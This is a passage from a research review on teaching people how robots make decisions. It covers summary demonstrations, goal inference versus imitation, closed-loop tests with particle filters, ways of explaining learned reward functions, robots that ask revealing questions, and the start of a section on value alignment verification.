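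The gridworld results were quite different. 27% of participants described inferring a goal, 15% described copying, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The choice of summary made no significant difference. People who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described copying. The overall averages imply that the unclassified majority also scored about 27%, so most people learned little from either summary.

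Reasoning about goals may not have caused the better predictions. Someone who notices that the program heads for blue tiles can both name a goal and predict well, while someone who sees no pattern may resort to copying the nearest arrow. The same question applies to Narayan's later result for people who reasoned in an IRL-like way.

The 20 participants who described a goal did no better with the IRL summary than with the imitation summary, which eight of them had seen. This contradicts the simulations, in which the IRL learner got only 22% of the test states right with the imitation summary. A likely reason is that people were solving an easier problem. The simulated learner had to estimate rewards for five colours, but a person could notice that the program stops on blue tiles and assume that it takes the shortest way to one. Few of the written answers mention the other colours, which determine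 what the program will cross to get there. Even the people classed as using IRL had mostly inferred a destination rather than the trade-offs in the reward function.

People also looked at features that neither learner used. Some thought the program was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it navigated only by colour. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shapes of the bar charts.

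### The case for goal inference

Psychologists have found much closer agreement between people and goal-inferring models than Lage and colleagues did. In one of three experiments in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), 23 people watched up to four paths that an animated "alien" took through a simple maze, then judged which of two paths it would take from a new starting point. This task is much like predicting a robot's behaviour from a summary. If the alien kept detouring through the same spot, people expected it to do so again, unless an obstacle explained the bend in its path.

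A model that inferred the alien's goal, including any stop on the way, had a correlation of 0.96 with people's average judgments, compared with 0.54 for a simple rule that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards. This is strong evidence that people can generalise from goals, but the rule is a weaker alternative than an imitation learner, and the researchers had told participants that the alien was intelligent. Another goal-inferring model, which allowed for a final destination but no stops, had a correlation of −0.03. A model that assumes people infer goals must therefore also include the kinds of goals they consider.

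In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) tested goal-based inference against imitation. Their 43 participants watched other players choose between slot machines that dispensed food, without seeing which food came out. The participants knew each player's tastes, which were either similar or opposite to their own, and then chose machines for themselves. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) model explained the choices better than an imitation model for almost every participant. The imitation model was a strong alternative because it could reverse the choices of a player with opposite tastes.

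However, these participants knew what the player wanted and had to work out what the machines contained. A passenger in a self-driving car, by contrast, can usually see the road but has to work out the car's priorities.

### The case for copying

Copying makes sense if the robot acts out of habit. If the delivery robot's training had taught it to leave its route whenever it saw a crowd, it would take the detour over the level crossing, and the imitation learner would be right.

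People sometimes expect others to act out of habit. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) described a new employee who knows that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 when the knobs in his home turned clockwise and 41 when they turned anticlockwise, so in the second case people leaned slightly towards expecting him to jam the door. In a further experiment, where his home knobs turned anticlockwise, the average was 33 if he was in a rush and 64 if he hesitated first.

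But people rarely expected someone to follow a habit when finding a route. After seeing a commuter take the same road home eight times, 86% still predicted that the commuter would use a new shortcut. Navigation may therefore be especially likely to prompt goal inference, and both Baker and colleagues' mazes and the gridworld involve navigation. Participants in these experiments were not asked about robots, which people may be quicker to see as following a routine.

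Someone who expects another person to follow a habit still has a theory of that person. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* lists habits among the things that goal-inference models can now infer much as people do. An imitation learner makes no such inference, but a person whose answers match its predictions may still be reasoning about why the robot acts as it does.

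The same person may also use both strategies. In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019), participants watched a player who knew which colour of token was currently valuable. They could copy the player's recent choices or work out which colour the player was after. In two studies with 30 people each, a model that shifted towards the more reliable strategy predicted 76.5% and 74.9% of participants' choices. The best copying model predicted about 71% in both studies, and the best goal-inferring model 68%. People relied more on copying when the goal was hard to infer and the player's actions were stable.

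This could explain why Lage and colleagues found so much copying in the HIV task. Participants could see how to reach a blue tile, but they couldn't know what a disguised drug does to six disguised measurements. The tasks also differ in how familiar they are and how the researchers displayed them, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

### Choosing a user model

The results are evidence against using one user model for every task. They don't show how to tell in advance which model to use, though it's reasonable to guess that people will copy when they don't understand how actions lead to outcomes. They also don't show that modelling the viewer is worth the effort, because no group saw random examples or a HIGHLIGHTS summary for comparison.

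For a designer who must choose between these two models without knowing the audience, the human results slightly favour imitation. People did better with the imitation summary in one task and equally well with either summary in the other. Two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, particularly when neither involved a physical robot. A designer could also hedge by combining approximate inference with coverage, as Huang and colleagues did, so that people who copy actions see an example of each strategy.

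Later work has mostly continued to model people as IRL learners. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) poses essentially the same summary problem and measures a demonstration's value by its behaviour equivalence class. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) still describes IRL as the typical student model in machine teaching, though it also mentions a technique for personalising summaries.

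People given the same task and the same summary in the gridworld study described different strategies, so it makes sense to personalise the examples. Lage and colleagues recommend involving the viewer in choosing them. A program could start by asking the viewer to predict the robot's actions in states where the two learners' predictions differ. Someone who expects the delivery robot to take the 60-second detour may be copying its actions, and probably needs to see it go straight on along a crowded street.

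## Lessons that test the learner

A fixed set of example clips can't show whether a viewer has understood it. Every viewer sees the same clips in the same order, even one who missed the point of the first. A teacher who asks the viewer to predict the robot's next route can catch a misunderstanding and correct it.

Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons arrived at this idea after two attempts to design a better fixed lesson. Their studies used small maps on a screen. In the delivery task, a robot carries a package to a destination and loses 1 point for each action and another 3 for each patch of mud it crosses. In the skateboard task, the robot can pick up a skateboard, after which it loses fewer points for moving. Participants knew which features affected the score but not by how much. After the lesson, they were given new maps and had to steer the robot along the route they thought it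 would take. The researchers drew the mud as plain coloured squares so that nobody could guess from everyday experience that a robot would avoid it.

### Ordering the examples

The demonstrations that Brown and Niekum's teaching algorithm picks often show a robot choosing between two routes that are almost equally good. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that people would struggle to learn from such examples without seeing easier ones first. They ranked each demonstration by the size of its behaviour equivalence class, the set of reward functions that it fits. A smaller set means that the demonstration is more informative. Their program sorted 25,600 possible demonstrations of the delivery task and built a lesson that ran from the least informative to the most. It also favoured simple maps that looked like the previous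 one, so that viewers would notice the one new patch of mud that had changed the robot's route.

The same measure was also a good guide to how hard a test is. When many different weights lead to the correct route, a person who knows the weights only roughly can still find it. Across two studies with 162 people in total, participants found the best route in 89% of easy tests, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones.

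The amount of information in a demonstration was a poor predictor of how much people learned from it. In the first study, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per task, with low, medium or maximum information. They got 67%, 65% and 61% of the tests right, respectively, so they learned no better from the maximum-information demonstrations than from the low-information ones. They also tended to rate the maximum-information demonstrations as less informative.

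The second study gave 108 people five demonstrations per task. Some saw them from easy to hard, some from hard to easy, and some saw only highly informative ones. Overall, the order made no difference (p = 0.98). On the hard tests, people who had seen only highly informative examples got 46% right, compared with 34% for those who had worked up from easy ones. Lee and colleagues point out that people did best when the tests resembled the examples, which could mean they were partly copying. Simple, similar-looking maps had a clearer benefit. People who saw them got 45% of the hard tests right, compared with 31% for people who saw cluttered, dissimilar maps (p < 0.001), but the benefit didn't extend to the easier tests.

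Some participants left comments about how they had worked out the routes. Two people sorted these comments independently, and both found that about three times as many described weighing rewards as described copying. Comments about rewards were more common in the second study (68%) than in the first (32%), perhaps because more examples give people a better chance of seeing a reason behind them. However, the comments were optional, and the tutorial had explained that the robot's score depended on a weighted set of features, which may have led participants to think in terms of rewards.

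### Examples that contradict expectations

The 2021 method did not account for what the viewer already knew, so it would have rated a demonstration as equally informative the second time someone saw it. It also measured information by comparing the robot's route with routes that differed by one action, and some of these made no sense. For example, one route avoided the mud on the way out and then went through it later, which no set of weights would lead a robot to do.

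In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the same researchers compared the robot's route with the one that the viewer probably expects. Suppose each action costs 1 and crossing a patch of mud costs an extra 3. The direct route to the destination takes six actions and crosses one patch, so it costs 9. Going round the mud takes eight actions and costs 8, so the robot goes round. A viewer who expected it to go straight through learns that mud costs at least as much as two actions.

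This conclusion is a constraint of the kind that Cakmak and Lopes used, except that the alternative is now a whole route that the viewer has in mind:

θ · (μ_robot − μ_expected) ≥ 0

The robot's route takes two more actions than the expected route but crosses one fewer patch of mud. If each action costs 1 and each patch of mud costs m, the constraint is m − 2 ≥ 0.

The program then searches for an example that will surprise someone who has learned this. It adds a second patch of mud that blocks the short detour, so the shortest route without mud takes ten actions. The direct route still crosses only one patch and has a total cost of 9, so the robot goes straight through. A viewer who has just seen it avoid mud may well expect it to go round again. The robot's route takes four fewer actions than the expected route but crosses one more patch of mud, which gives 4 − m ≥ 0. Together, the two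 demonstrations show that crossing a patch of mud has the same cost as two to four actions.

To find such examples, the program samples reward weights that the viewer might believe and computes the route each would produce. It then chooses the demonstration whose constraints would rule out the largest share of the weights the viewer still considers possible, updates its model of the viewer, and repeats.

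In the experiment, 216 people learned three tasks, and the researchers excluded four people for very poor performance. Half the participants saw examples chosen to contradict their likely expectations, and the other half saw examples chosen by the 2021 method. In each half, some people learned about the features gradually, for instance learning about mud before the recharging station. Every version of a lesson gave the same total information about the weights.

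Choosing examples based on what people were likely to expect made no significant difference overall (p = 0.49). It raised accuracy on the hard tests from 37% to 44%, but lowered it on the easy ones from 90% to 83%. People also found these lessons more mentally demanding. Introducing the features gradually had no significant effect by itself. The researchers suggest this may be because each task had only three features.

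Only one of the two groups that saw the surprising examples did worse on the easy tests. People who also gradually learned the features got 91% of the easy tests right, as many as anyone else, while the other group got only 75%. The researchers had also changed how the program chose some of that group's examples, to keep the lessons the same length, so it is hard to say exactly what caused the lower score.

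In a later analysis for a doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) found that both effects were significant only in the skateboard task. There, accuracy rose from 27% to 49% on hard tests but fell from 77% to 59% on easy ones. Averaged over the three tasks, that 22-point rise is enough to produce the whole 7-point gain.

Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to the program moving on before people had grasped the early ideas that the easy tests depended on. In the mud example, for instance, someone who misses the point of the first demonstration may still think that mud carries no penalty. This person expects the robot to go straight through the mud in the second demonstration. It does, so a demonstration designed to correct a different mistake seems to confirm this one.

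A more recent method has the same weakness. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe it in *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume of workshop papers that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) edited. The program earns a reward for showing actions that are likely under the robot's true reward function but unlikely under the ones that the viewer has in mind:

score = P(action | true reward) / average of P(action | guessed reward)

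The probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q-value. Suppose the viewer has seen the first mud demonstration and thinks the penalty for mud might be 3, 5 or 7. If the second map offers only the two routes, and each extra penalty point makes a route e times less likely relative to the other, the probability of going straight through is 73% under the true penalty of 3. It averages 35% across the three guesses, so the demonstration scores 73/35, or about 2.1. A map without mud would score 1, because every guess leads to the same prediction.

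Unlike the 2017 method, this one doesn't need a fixed list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. In a simulated grid with three goals, it helped a Bayesian learner recover the rewards more accurately. The researchers haven't yet tried it with people. The formula also uses the beliefs of a simulated learner who has understood every demonstration so far.

### How a wrong answer changes the model of the learner

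Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, used tests to check such assumptions during the lesson. Their program uses a particle filter to track what the person seems to believe. The filter represents a belief as a large collection of guesses about the reward weights. Each guess, called a particle, is weighted by how likely the person is to hold it.

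Every demonstration adds constraints, such as mud costing at least two actions. Particles that satisfy a constraint keep their full weight, while the others lose weight according to how far they are from satisfying it. In the filter's formula, the new weight is the old one multiplied by a factor proportional to

1 if μ · x ≥ 0, or exp(κ μ · x) if μ · x < 0

where x is the particle, μ is the direction that satisfies the constraint, and κ sets how quickly the weight falls.

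A wrong answer also produces a constraint, but this one reflects what the person seems to believe. Suppose a test map offers a two-action detour around a patch of mud, and the person steers the robot straight through. That route would be better only if crossing the mud were no worse than taking two extra actions, so the filter shifts towards low penalties for mud.

The table shows this for a simplified filter with three guesses about the penalty for mud. With distance measured in penalty points and κ set to 2, a guess that misses a constraint by one point keeps about 14% of its weight.

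| Guess about the cost of mud | Before the lesson | After both demonstrations | After the wrong answer | After another two-action detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 11% | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 33% | 79% | 50% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 11% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

After the demonstrations, the program would have estimated that the person had probably understood. The wrong answer makes it just as likely that the person thinks the penalty for mud is only 1, so the program shows another detour.

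Under the earlier models of exact learners, this answer would have left no possible costs. The first demonstration would have ruled out a cost of 1, the second a cost of 5, and the wrong answer a cost of 3. The particle filter keeps unlikely guesses instead of ruling them out immediately. It can also replace guesses that have lost most of their weight with new ones near the more plausible guesses, and it resets if an answer contradicts nearly all the guesses.

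The filter still relies on the assumption that people answer by weighing up rewards. If someone goes through the mud by accident, or because the robot did so on a similar-looking map, the filter will attribute to them a belief about the penalty for mud that they don't hold. Further tests might correct the error, but a single answer isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### The full teaching loop

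The program divides the reward function into lessons, each about a few related constraints, such as the upper and lower limits on the penalty for crossing mud. It shows the demonstrations for one lesson and then tests the person on each idea, using maps that look different from the examples and contain distracting clutter. If the person gets a test wrong, the program shows the correct route next to the person's answer. It then demonstrates the missed idea again on a simpler map and gives another test. If that answer is also wrong, the program gives only tests and corrections until the person gets one right.

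Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online to learn the delivery and skateboard tasks, and analysed 68 in each of three groups:

- The demonstrations-only group saw a fixed lesson chosen by the 2022 method. This was the baseline.
- The tests-and-feedback group also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct answer if they got it wrong.
- The full-loop group also got the extra demonstrations and tests.

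The researchers matched the groups on the median number of demonstrations and tests combined, which was 11 for the delivery task and 22 for the skateboard task. They measured performance on the final tests by regret, which is how much less reward a person's predicted route earned than the robot's best route. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations only, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full loop. The full loop reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations only (p = 0.027).

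The study is good evidence that the full loop works better than demonstrations alone, but only weak evidence about which part of the loop was responsible. Most of the benefit seems to have come from testing people and correcting them, since tests and feedback account for 0.13 of the total reduction of 0.18, and the extra demonstrations and tests for only 0.05. But the tests-and-feedback group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

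Most of the improvement was again in the skateboard task, where the full loop cut regret from 0.62 to 0.33. Judging from the overall averages, regret fell much less in the delivery task, from about 0.22 to 0.15. Lee and colleagues suggest that the loop helps more when a task is difficult. This is plausible, because a person who understands a simple task from the demonstrations has nothing to correct, but two tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

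The baseline also makes the 43% harder to interpret. The 2022 method did not beat the 2021 method overall, and the 2021 study found no overall benefit from its way of ordering examples. None of these studies included people who saw random demonstrations, so they can't show how much the full loop improves on ordinary exposure to a robot.

Practice may also explain part of the gain. The final test asked people to steer the robot along its best route, which the full-loop group had already done many times with corrections, while the demonstrations-only group had only watched. Because the researchers matched the median length of the lessons, people in the full loop who kept making mistakes could get more teaching than anyone in the baseline group. The method is meant to give extra help to those who need it, but this takes more of their time.

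People didn't notice the improvement. Their ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.41). In the skateboard task, the tests-and-feedback group found the lesson less usable than the demonstrations-only group did (an average of 2.64 out of 5, compared with 3.21). Several people in the tests-and-feedback group wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. A designer who relied on user ratings might therefore drop the tests, even though the people who took them seem, if anything, to have learned more.

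A program could also tell people that the penalty for mud is three times the penalty for an action. The 2022 paper argues that people may struggle to work out a robot's behaviour from numbers, especially when there are many features or the features are hard to define, such as how aggressively a car drives. *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) examines both ways of teaching together.

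### Letting people choose the examples

People may be better than a particle filter at identifying what confuses them. In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) let people set up a scene on the screen, for instance by moving the robot or removing an obstacle, and ask what the robot would do there. But people can ask only about gaps they are aware of. Someone who has never thought about mud won't ask what the robot does when it reaches mud. Qian and Unhelkar therefore also built a teaching program that chooses examples, and let people combine its examples with their own questions.

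They tested this with 24 people aged 18 to 31, who each learned about three simulated robots. One carried out rescue tasks in a fixed order of priority, one navigated a room with numbered doors, and one sorted recycling from a conveyor belt. For each robot, participants could see 25 examples, each showing a scene and the robot's action in it. They learned about one robot from examples that a program chose, one from examples that they requested, and one from a mixture of the two that they controlled. Afterwards, they predicted the robot's action in 20 scenes and ranked its objectives.

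On average, people predicted 75% of the actions correctly. They scored higher with the mixture than with the program's examples for all three robots, and about the same with their own requests as with the mixture. However, how the examples were chosen had no statistically significant effect on people's predictions (p = 0.17) or their understanding of the robots' objectives (p = 0.22).

The largest difference was for the recycling robot, where people averaged 90% with the mixture and 68% with the program's examples alone. Each participant learned about each robot in only one way, so each average comes from just eight people. The program's examples also came from different algorithms in the two conditions, with Huang and colleagues' 2017 method used in the program-only condition and Qian and Unhelkar's own algorithm used in the mixture. Even a reliable difference could therefore have been due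 to the algorithm rather than the chance to ask questions.

The evidence that people like to request examples is somewhat better. The method of choosing examples had a barely significant effect on how participants rated the learning experience (p = 0.049), and 92% said being able to request examples was important. Three quarters wanted both kinds of example and preferred to decide the balance themselves. Some used their requests to test a theory about the robot's priorities.

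The study also found that the number of situations, or states, a robot can be in is a poor predictor of how hard it is to understand. The recycling robot had about 80,000 states and the navigation robot only 400, but many participants found the navigation robot the hardest of the three to understand. One likely reason is that it sometimes drove backwards when people expected it to turn round.

### Explaining mistakes

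School pupils sometimes remember mathematics better when they have to explain why a solution is wrong. Narayan tried this with robots in a 2025 thesis, posted online in 2026. The study used the same kind of delivery and skateboard tasks, with a fixed lesson based on Lee and colleagues' work. All participants saw demonstrations, took tests and got feedback on their mistakes.

The tests differed between three groups. The 14 people in the control group predicted the robot's route. Another 13 predicted the route and explained their reasoning. The remaining 12 first saw an incorrect route and explained what was wrong with it, then gave the correct route and explained that too. To make the errors realistic, Narayan used the most common mistake that Lee and colleagues' participants had made on each test. In the mud example, this might be a route that goes straight through the mud when the robot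 should take a two-action detour.

All 39 participants took a final test straight after the lesson, and 30 returned for another one 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses, which included that people who saw incorrect routes would make the best predictions and retain the most. The groups did not differ significantly in how many routes they got right, how much regret their answers had, how much they thought each test had helped, or how taxing they found the lesson.

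The thesis nevertheless suggests that giving explanations improves retention, because both groups that gave them did slightly better on the second test than on the first, while the control group did slightly worse. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for regret). Only eight to twelve people per group took both tests, and those who came back may have differed from those who didn't. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. The study therefore leaves open whether explaining mistakes helps people remember a robot's behaviour.

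The explanations are more useful, because they give evidence about whether people infer goals or copy actions. The 25 people who had to explain their answers wrote 363 explanations. Two coders sorted these by type of reasoning and agreed on 78% of the ones they both read. Fifteen people reasoned mainly about rewards and costs. One wrote that a detour to the recharging station was "not worth it" because of the extra distance. Only two mainly referred back to earlier examples. Of the other eight, four mostly restated the task, three mostly said how confident or confused they were, and one fitted no category.

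This is better evidence than the optional comments in earlier studies, because everyone in these two groups had to explain each answer. It supports using an IRL-like user model for lessons like these. But the task participants were learning consisted almost entirely of trade-offs between a few known features, and being asked to explain their answers may have encouraged them to look for reasons. Some also wrote very short or nonsensical answers.

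## Robots that show their teachers what they have learned

In Lee and colleagues' lessons, the robot is assumed to have the right objective already, and only the person has something to learn. Many robots instead learn their objective from the person, who can't correct an error without knowing about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, and sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes farther away. The robot infers a reward function from these demonstrations and learns to keep the cup upright, but not to keep away from the laptop.

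The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't attending to it. The teacher can't always tell what the robot has learned, either. If the laptop is out of the way on the robot's next few trips, the robot carries the cup perfectly, just as a robot that avoids laptops would. The teacher then has no reason to give the demonstration that would correct it.

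Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, treat robot teaching as a two-way problem, in which the robot infers the person's reward function while the person infers what the robot has understood so far. They expect people to teach more efficiently when they can see the gaps in the robot's understanding. For this to work, an explanation has to give the teacher an accurate picture of the learned reward, and the teacher has to use that picture to teach better. A study can provide evidence that the picture is accurate without showing that the teaching improves.

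### Ways to show a learned reward

Suppose that the cup robot's learned weights are −10 for each second the cup is tilted, −2 for each second the hand is high above the table, and 0 for time spent near the laptop. A program could show this to the teacher in at least five ways:

| Explanation | What the teacher would see |
|---|---|
| Weights | Tilted cup −10, hand high above the table −2, near the laptop 0 |
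| Ranking of features | The tilt of the cup, then height, then the laptop |
| Trajectory | The arm carries the cup upright and passes 5 cm from the laptop |
| Counterfactual trajectory | The same movement next to one that passes 50 cm from the laptop, with nearly the same score |
| Question | Two movements with an upright cup, one near the laptop and one far from it, and a request to choose between them |

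Sanneman and Shah distinguish explanations in feature space, such as weights and rankings, from explanations in policy space, which show the behaviour the reward produces. The teacher has to interpret both kinds. The ranking would be the same if the laptop's weight were −1, so it doesn't show that the robot ignores the laptop completely. The trajectory shows the arm passing close to the laptop, but the teacher has to guess whether the robot had any reason to avoid it. The weights are exact, but the teacher has to work out what they mean for a particular movement.

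In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four measures of how closely a person's reward function matches a robot's. The results suggested that these measures capture two separate things: how similar the features and weights are, and how similarly the person and the robot would act. Someone might know that the cup robot ignores laptops and still be bad at predicting its path, so a study that uses only one kind of test can miss part of what people understand.

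Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared a broad range of ways to explain reward functions with different numbers of features. As the number of features grew, people found the reward functions more demanding and understood them less well. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information came with a higher workload. Grouping related features into abstractions worked next best. When there were many features, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings.

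This only partly supports Lee and colleagues' concern that people may struggle to work out a robot's behaviour from numbers. People seem able to use direct information about a reward, but it takes effort, which matters if they are also guiding a robot arm. The experiment measured how well people understood the rewards, but didn't test whether they could then teach a robot better ones.

Someone still has to decide which features to group. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, automated this with a method from information theory. It chooses groups Z to maximise

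I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

where X is the features and Y is the reward. I(Y; Z) is how much the groups reveal about the reward, I(X; Z) is how much detail about the features they retain, and β sets how heavily the method penalises detail. Both amounts are in bits.

For example, suppose a well-taught robot loses 10 points for passing close to a laptop, 9 for a phone, 2 for an apple and 1 for a fork. If all four are equally common, the full list has a complexity of 2 bits. Grouping them into electronics (−9.5) and other objects (−1.5) halves the complexity to 1 bit, and each value is off by only 0.5. A single group with a value of −5.5 has no complexity, but its values are off by 4 on average. If the robot had learned nothing about laptops, the method would probably group the laptop with the fork, which could expose the mistake.

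The researchers tested such explanations with people in two tasks, moving around a grid and collecting coloured samples. In both, people had a higher workload when the explanations were more complex, and knew less about the features when the explanations distorted the reward more. But distortion was related to how well people understood the robot's behaviour only in the grid task. The sample task had more complicated displays, so a good abstraction may not help if people can't read it.

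*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) covers visual, haptic (touch-based) and auditory ways for robots to show what they have learned. It also distinguishes explicit signals, such as highlighting the places a robot has learned to reach, from what people pick up implicitly while teaching. For instance, someone trying out different walking patterns in a robotic exoskeleton can feel how it is adapting.

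### Pairs of trajectories with their scores

Listing weights works only if the reward function has a manageable number of named features. A learned reward function may be a neural network that takes in a whole scene and produces a number. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains such a function by showing part of a robot's trajectory next to an alternative that starts in the same state, with the average reward for each. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight gets 4 and one that swerves towards the other lane gets 2. A viewer can guess that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

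There are far too many possible alternatives to show them all, so the program scores each pair on six criteria:

- Validity is the size of the difference between the two rewards.
- Proximity is how similar the two trajectories are.
- Diversity is how much the pair differs from those the viewer has already seen.
- State importance is how strongly the robot's policy favours some actions at the starting point, calculated from entropy as in Huang and colleagues' work on critical states.
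- Realism is higher when the alternative earns more reward, since a robot trained on this reward would be more likely to do it.
- Sparsity is higher for shorter trajectories, which are easier to compare.

The program adds up these scores, with a weight for each criterion. The researchers suggest trying different sets of weights and keeping whichever is most informative for a particular user.

To find good pairs, the main algorithm tries every state in the original trajectory as a starting point. From each one, it explores a tree of possible actions. It picks a branch that either looks promising or has rarely been tried, adds an action, completes the trajectory with random actions and scores the resulting pair. It then uses the score to update its estimates for all the actions that led there. After ten rounds, it fixes the best next action and repeats the process until the alternative trajectory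 is complete. The viewer sees the best pair found across all starting points. A simpler algorithm makes the robot deviate from its original path a few times and then lets it follow its usual policy.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated burning building, where the robot has to rescue seven people and reduce the fire. They used IRL to learn a reward function from 1,000 expert runs and produced a pair for each of 1,000 further runs. A neural network then learned from the pairs in place of a person. It got better at predicting the rewards for new trajectories, though not perfectly, and could judge which of two would score higher.

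This shows that the pairs contain useful information, but not that people can extract it. A neural network can learn from hundreds of pairs, while a teacher might look at ten and may get bored or jump to conclusions from the first.

The validity criterion could make it harder to find features that the robot has overlooked. Suppose the cup robot's original movement passes 5 cm from the laptop. An alternative that tips the cup would get a much lower reward, so it scores well on validity, but it only shows that the robot's reward depends on tilting. An alternative that passes 50 cm from the laptop would reveal that the robot ignores this distance, but its validity is nearly zero because it would get almost the same reward as the original. The realism criterion favours the second alternative, since the robot would rarely tip the cup, so the choice depends on how the criteria are weighted. A program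 for finding neglected features should probably look for pairs of movements that differ in ways the teacher cares about but earn the same reward.

### Questions that reveal what the robot knows

A teacher who only watches pairs of trajectories spends time without teaching the robot anything. If the robot also asks which of the two the teacher prefers, it can learn from the answer. Robots that learn this way usually ask the question that will reveal the most about the teacher's preferences.

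Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that such questions can mislead the teacher. Their example is a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. It might show one trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and never stacks them. The robot will learn a lot about height from the answer, but the teacher may conclude that it doesn't know where the dishes go.

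To avoid this, the researchers model what the teacher infers from a question. They summarise the robot's knowledge as z, which lists the average and standard deviation of each feature across the trajectories that the robot might choose, given what it has learned. A standard deviation of zero for stacking distance means that the robot is sure where to put the dishes. The model assumes that people expect questions to resemble this knowledge:

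P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the averages and standard deviations of the features across the trajectories in question Q. The teacher uses Bayes' rule to combine the last few questions and judge which z is most likely.

Suppose the teacher is considering two possibilities. Either the robot is sure about stacking and unsure about height, or it is unsure about both. The table gives the average and standard deviation of each feature, in tens of centimetres:

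| | Distance from the stack | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Robot unsure about height only | 0 ± 0 | 3 ± 2 |
| Robot unsure about both | 1 ± 1 | 3 ± 2 |
| Question in which both trajectories stack the dishes | 0 ± 0 | 3 ± 2 |
| Question in which one trajectory misses the stack by 20 cm | 1 ± 1 | 3 ± 2 |

If both trajectories stack the dishes, the question exactly matches a robot that is unsure only about height. The question's squared distance from a robot that is unsure about both height and where the dishes go is 2, so that possibility gets a relative weight of exp(−2), or about 0.14. A teacher who considered the two possibilities equally likely before the question would be 88% sure afterward that the robot knows where the dishes go. If one trajectory misses the stack, the teacher would be only 12% sure of this.

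The robot chooses the question with the highest total of

(information it expects to gain) + λ × (teacher's belief in the robot's true z)

Suppose the misleading question would give the robot 0.9 bits of information and the clearer one 0.7. A robot that considers only its own learning would ask the misleading question. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.02 and 1.58, so the robot asks the clearer one. As the robot learns more, it has less left to learn, and its questions gradually turn into demonstrations of what it has learned.

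The simulations measured how fast the robot learned and how much its questions revealed to the teacher about what it knew. Questions chosen for only one of these goals did no better than random questions on the other. The method that combined both goals did about as well on each measure as the method designed for it. However, the simulated teachers interpreted questions with the same model that the robot used to choose them, so the simulations can't test whether the model fits people.

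An online survey of 50 people tested whether a robot's questions can show people what it has learned. A robot arm asked about its height, its distance from a ball and whether it should finish above a bowl. After watching three questions, participants rated how well the robot understood each preference. They correctly rated it as less sure about height when it was unsure only about height, and as less sure about both height and distance from the ball when it was unsure about both (p < 0.001). All the questions were designed to reveal what the robot had learned, so the survey couldn't show whether they were clearer than ordinary ones.

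The researchers made that comparison with a real robot arm and ten people, who taught it three tasks by answering eight questions for each. People rated the combined method's questions as easier, more revealing and better focused (p < 0.01 for each). Their ratings of how well the robot's final behaviour matched what they wanted did not differ significantly (p = 0.23). These tests have 78 degrees of freedom, but comparing two averages from each of ten people would give only nine. The analysis therefore seems to treat several answers from the same person as independent, which would make the p-values too small.

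A second study with ten new people checked whether teachers' beliefs were accurate. The robot was supposed to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and how far back to place it, but the researchers secretly prevented it from learning about the cup. After twelve questions chosen only to inform the robot, participants were undecided about all three preferences, including the two it had learned. They found the combined method easier to interpret (p < 0.001). This suggests more strongly than the earlier ratings did that asking questions only to inform the robot leaves people unsure what it knows, but the sample was again very small.

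### A driving test for the robot's values

A teacher may also want to check the robot's objective before relying on it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the shortest set of questions that can do this, which they compare to a driving test. A robot counts as aligned if, in every state s,

V*(s) − V_robot(s) ≤ ε

V* is the highest expected total reward that any policy could earn from that state, and V_robot is the expected total reward of the robot's policy. Both use the person's reward function. If ε is zero, the robot must always act as well as possible according to that function.

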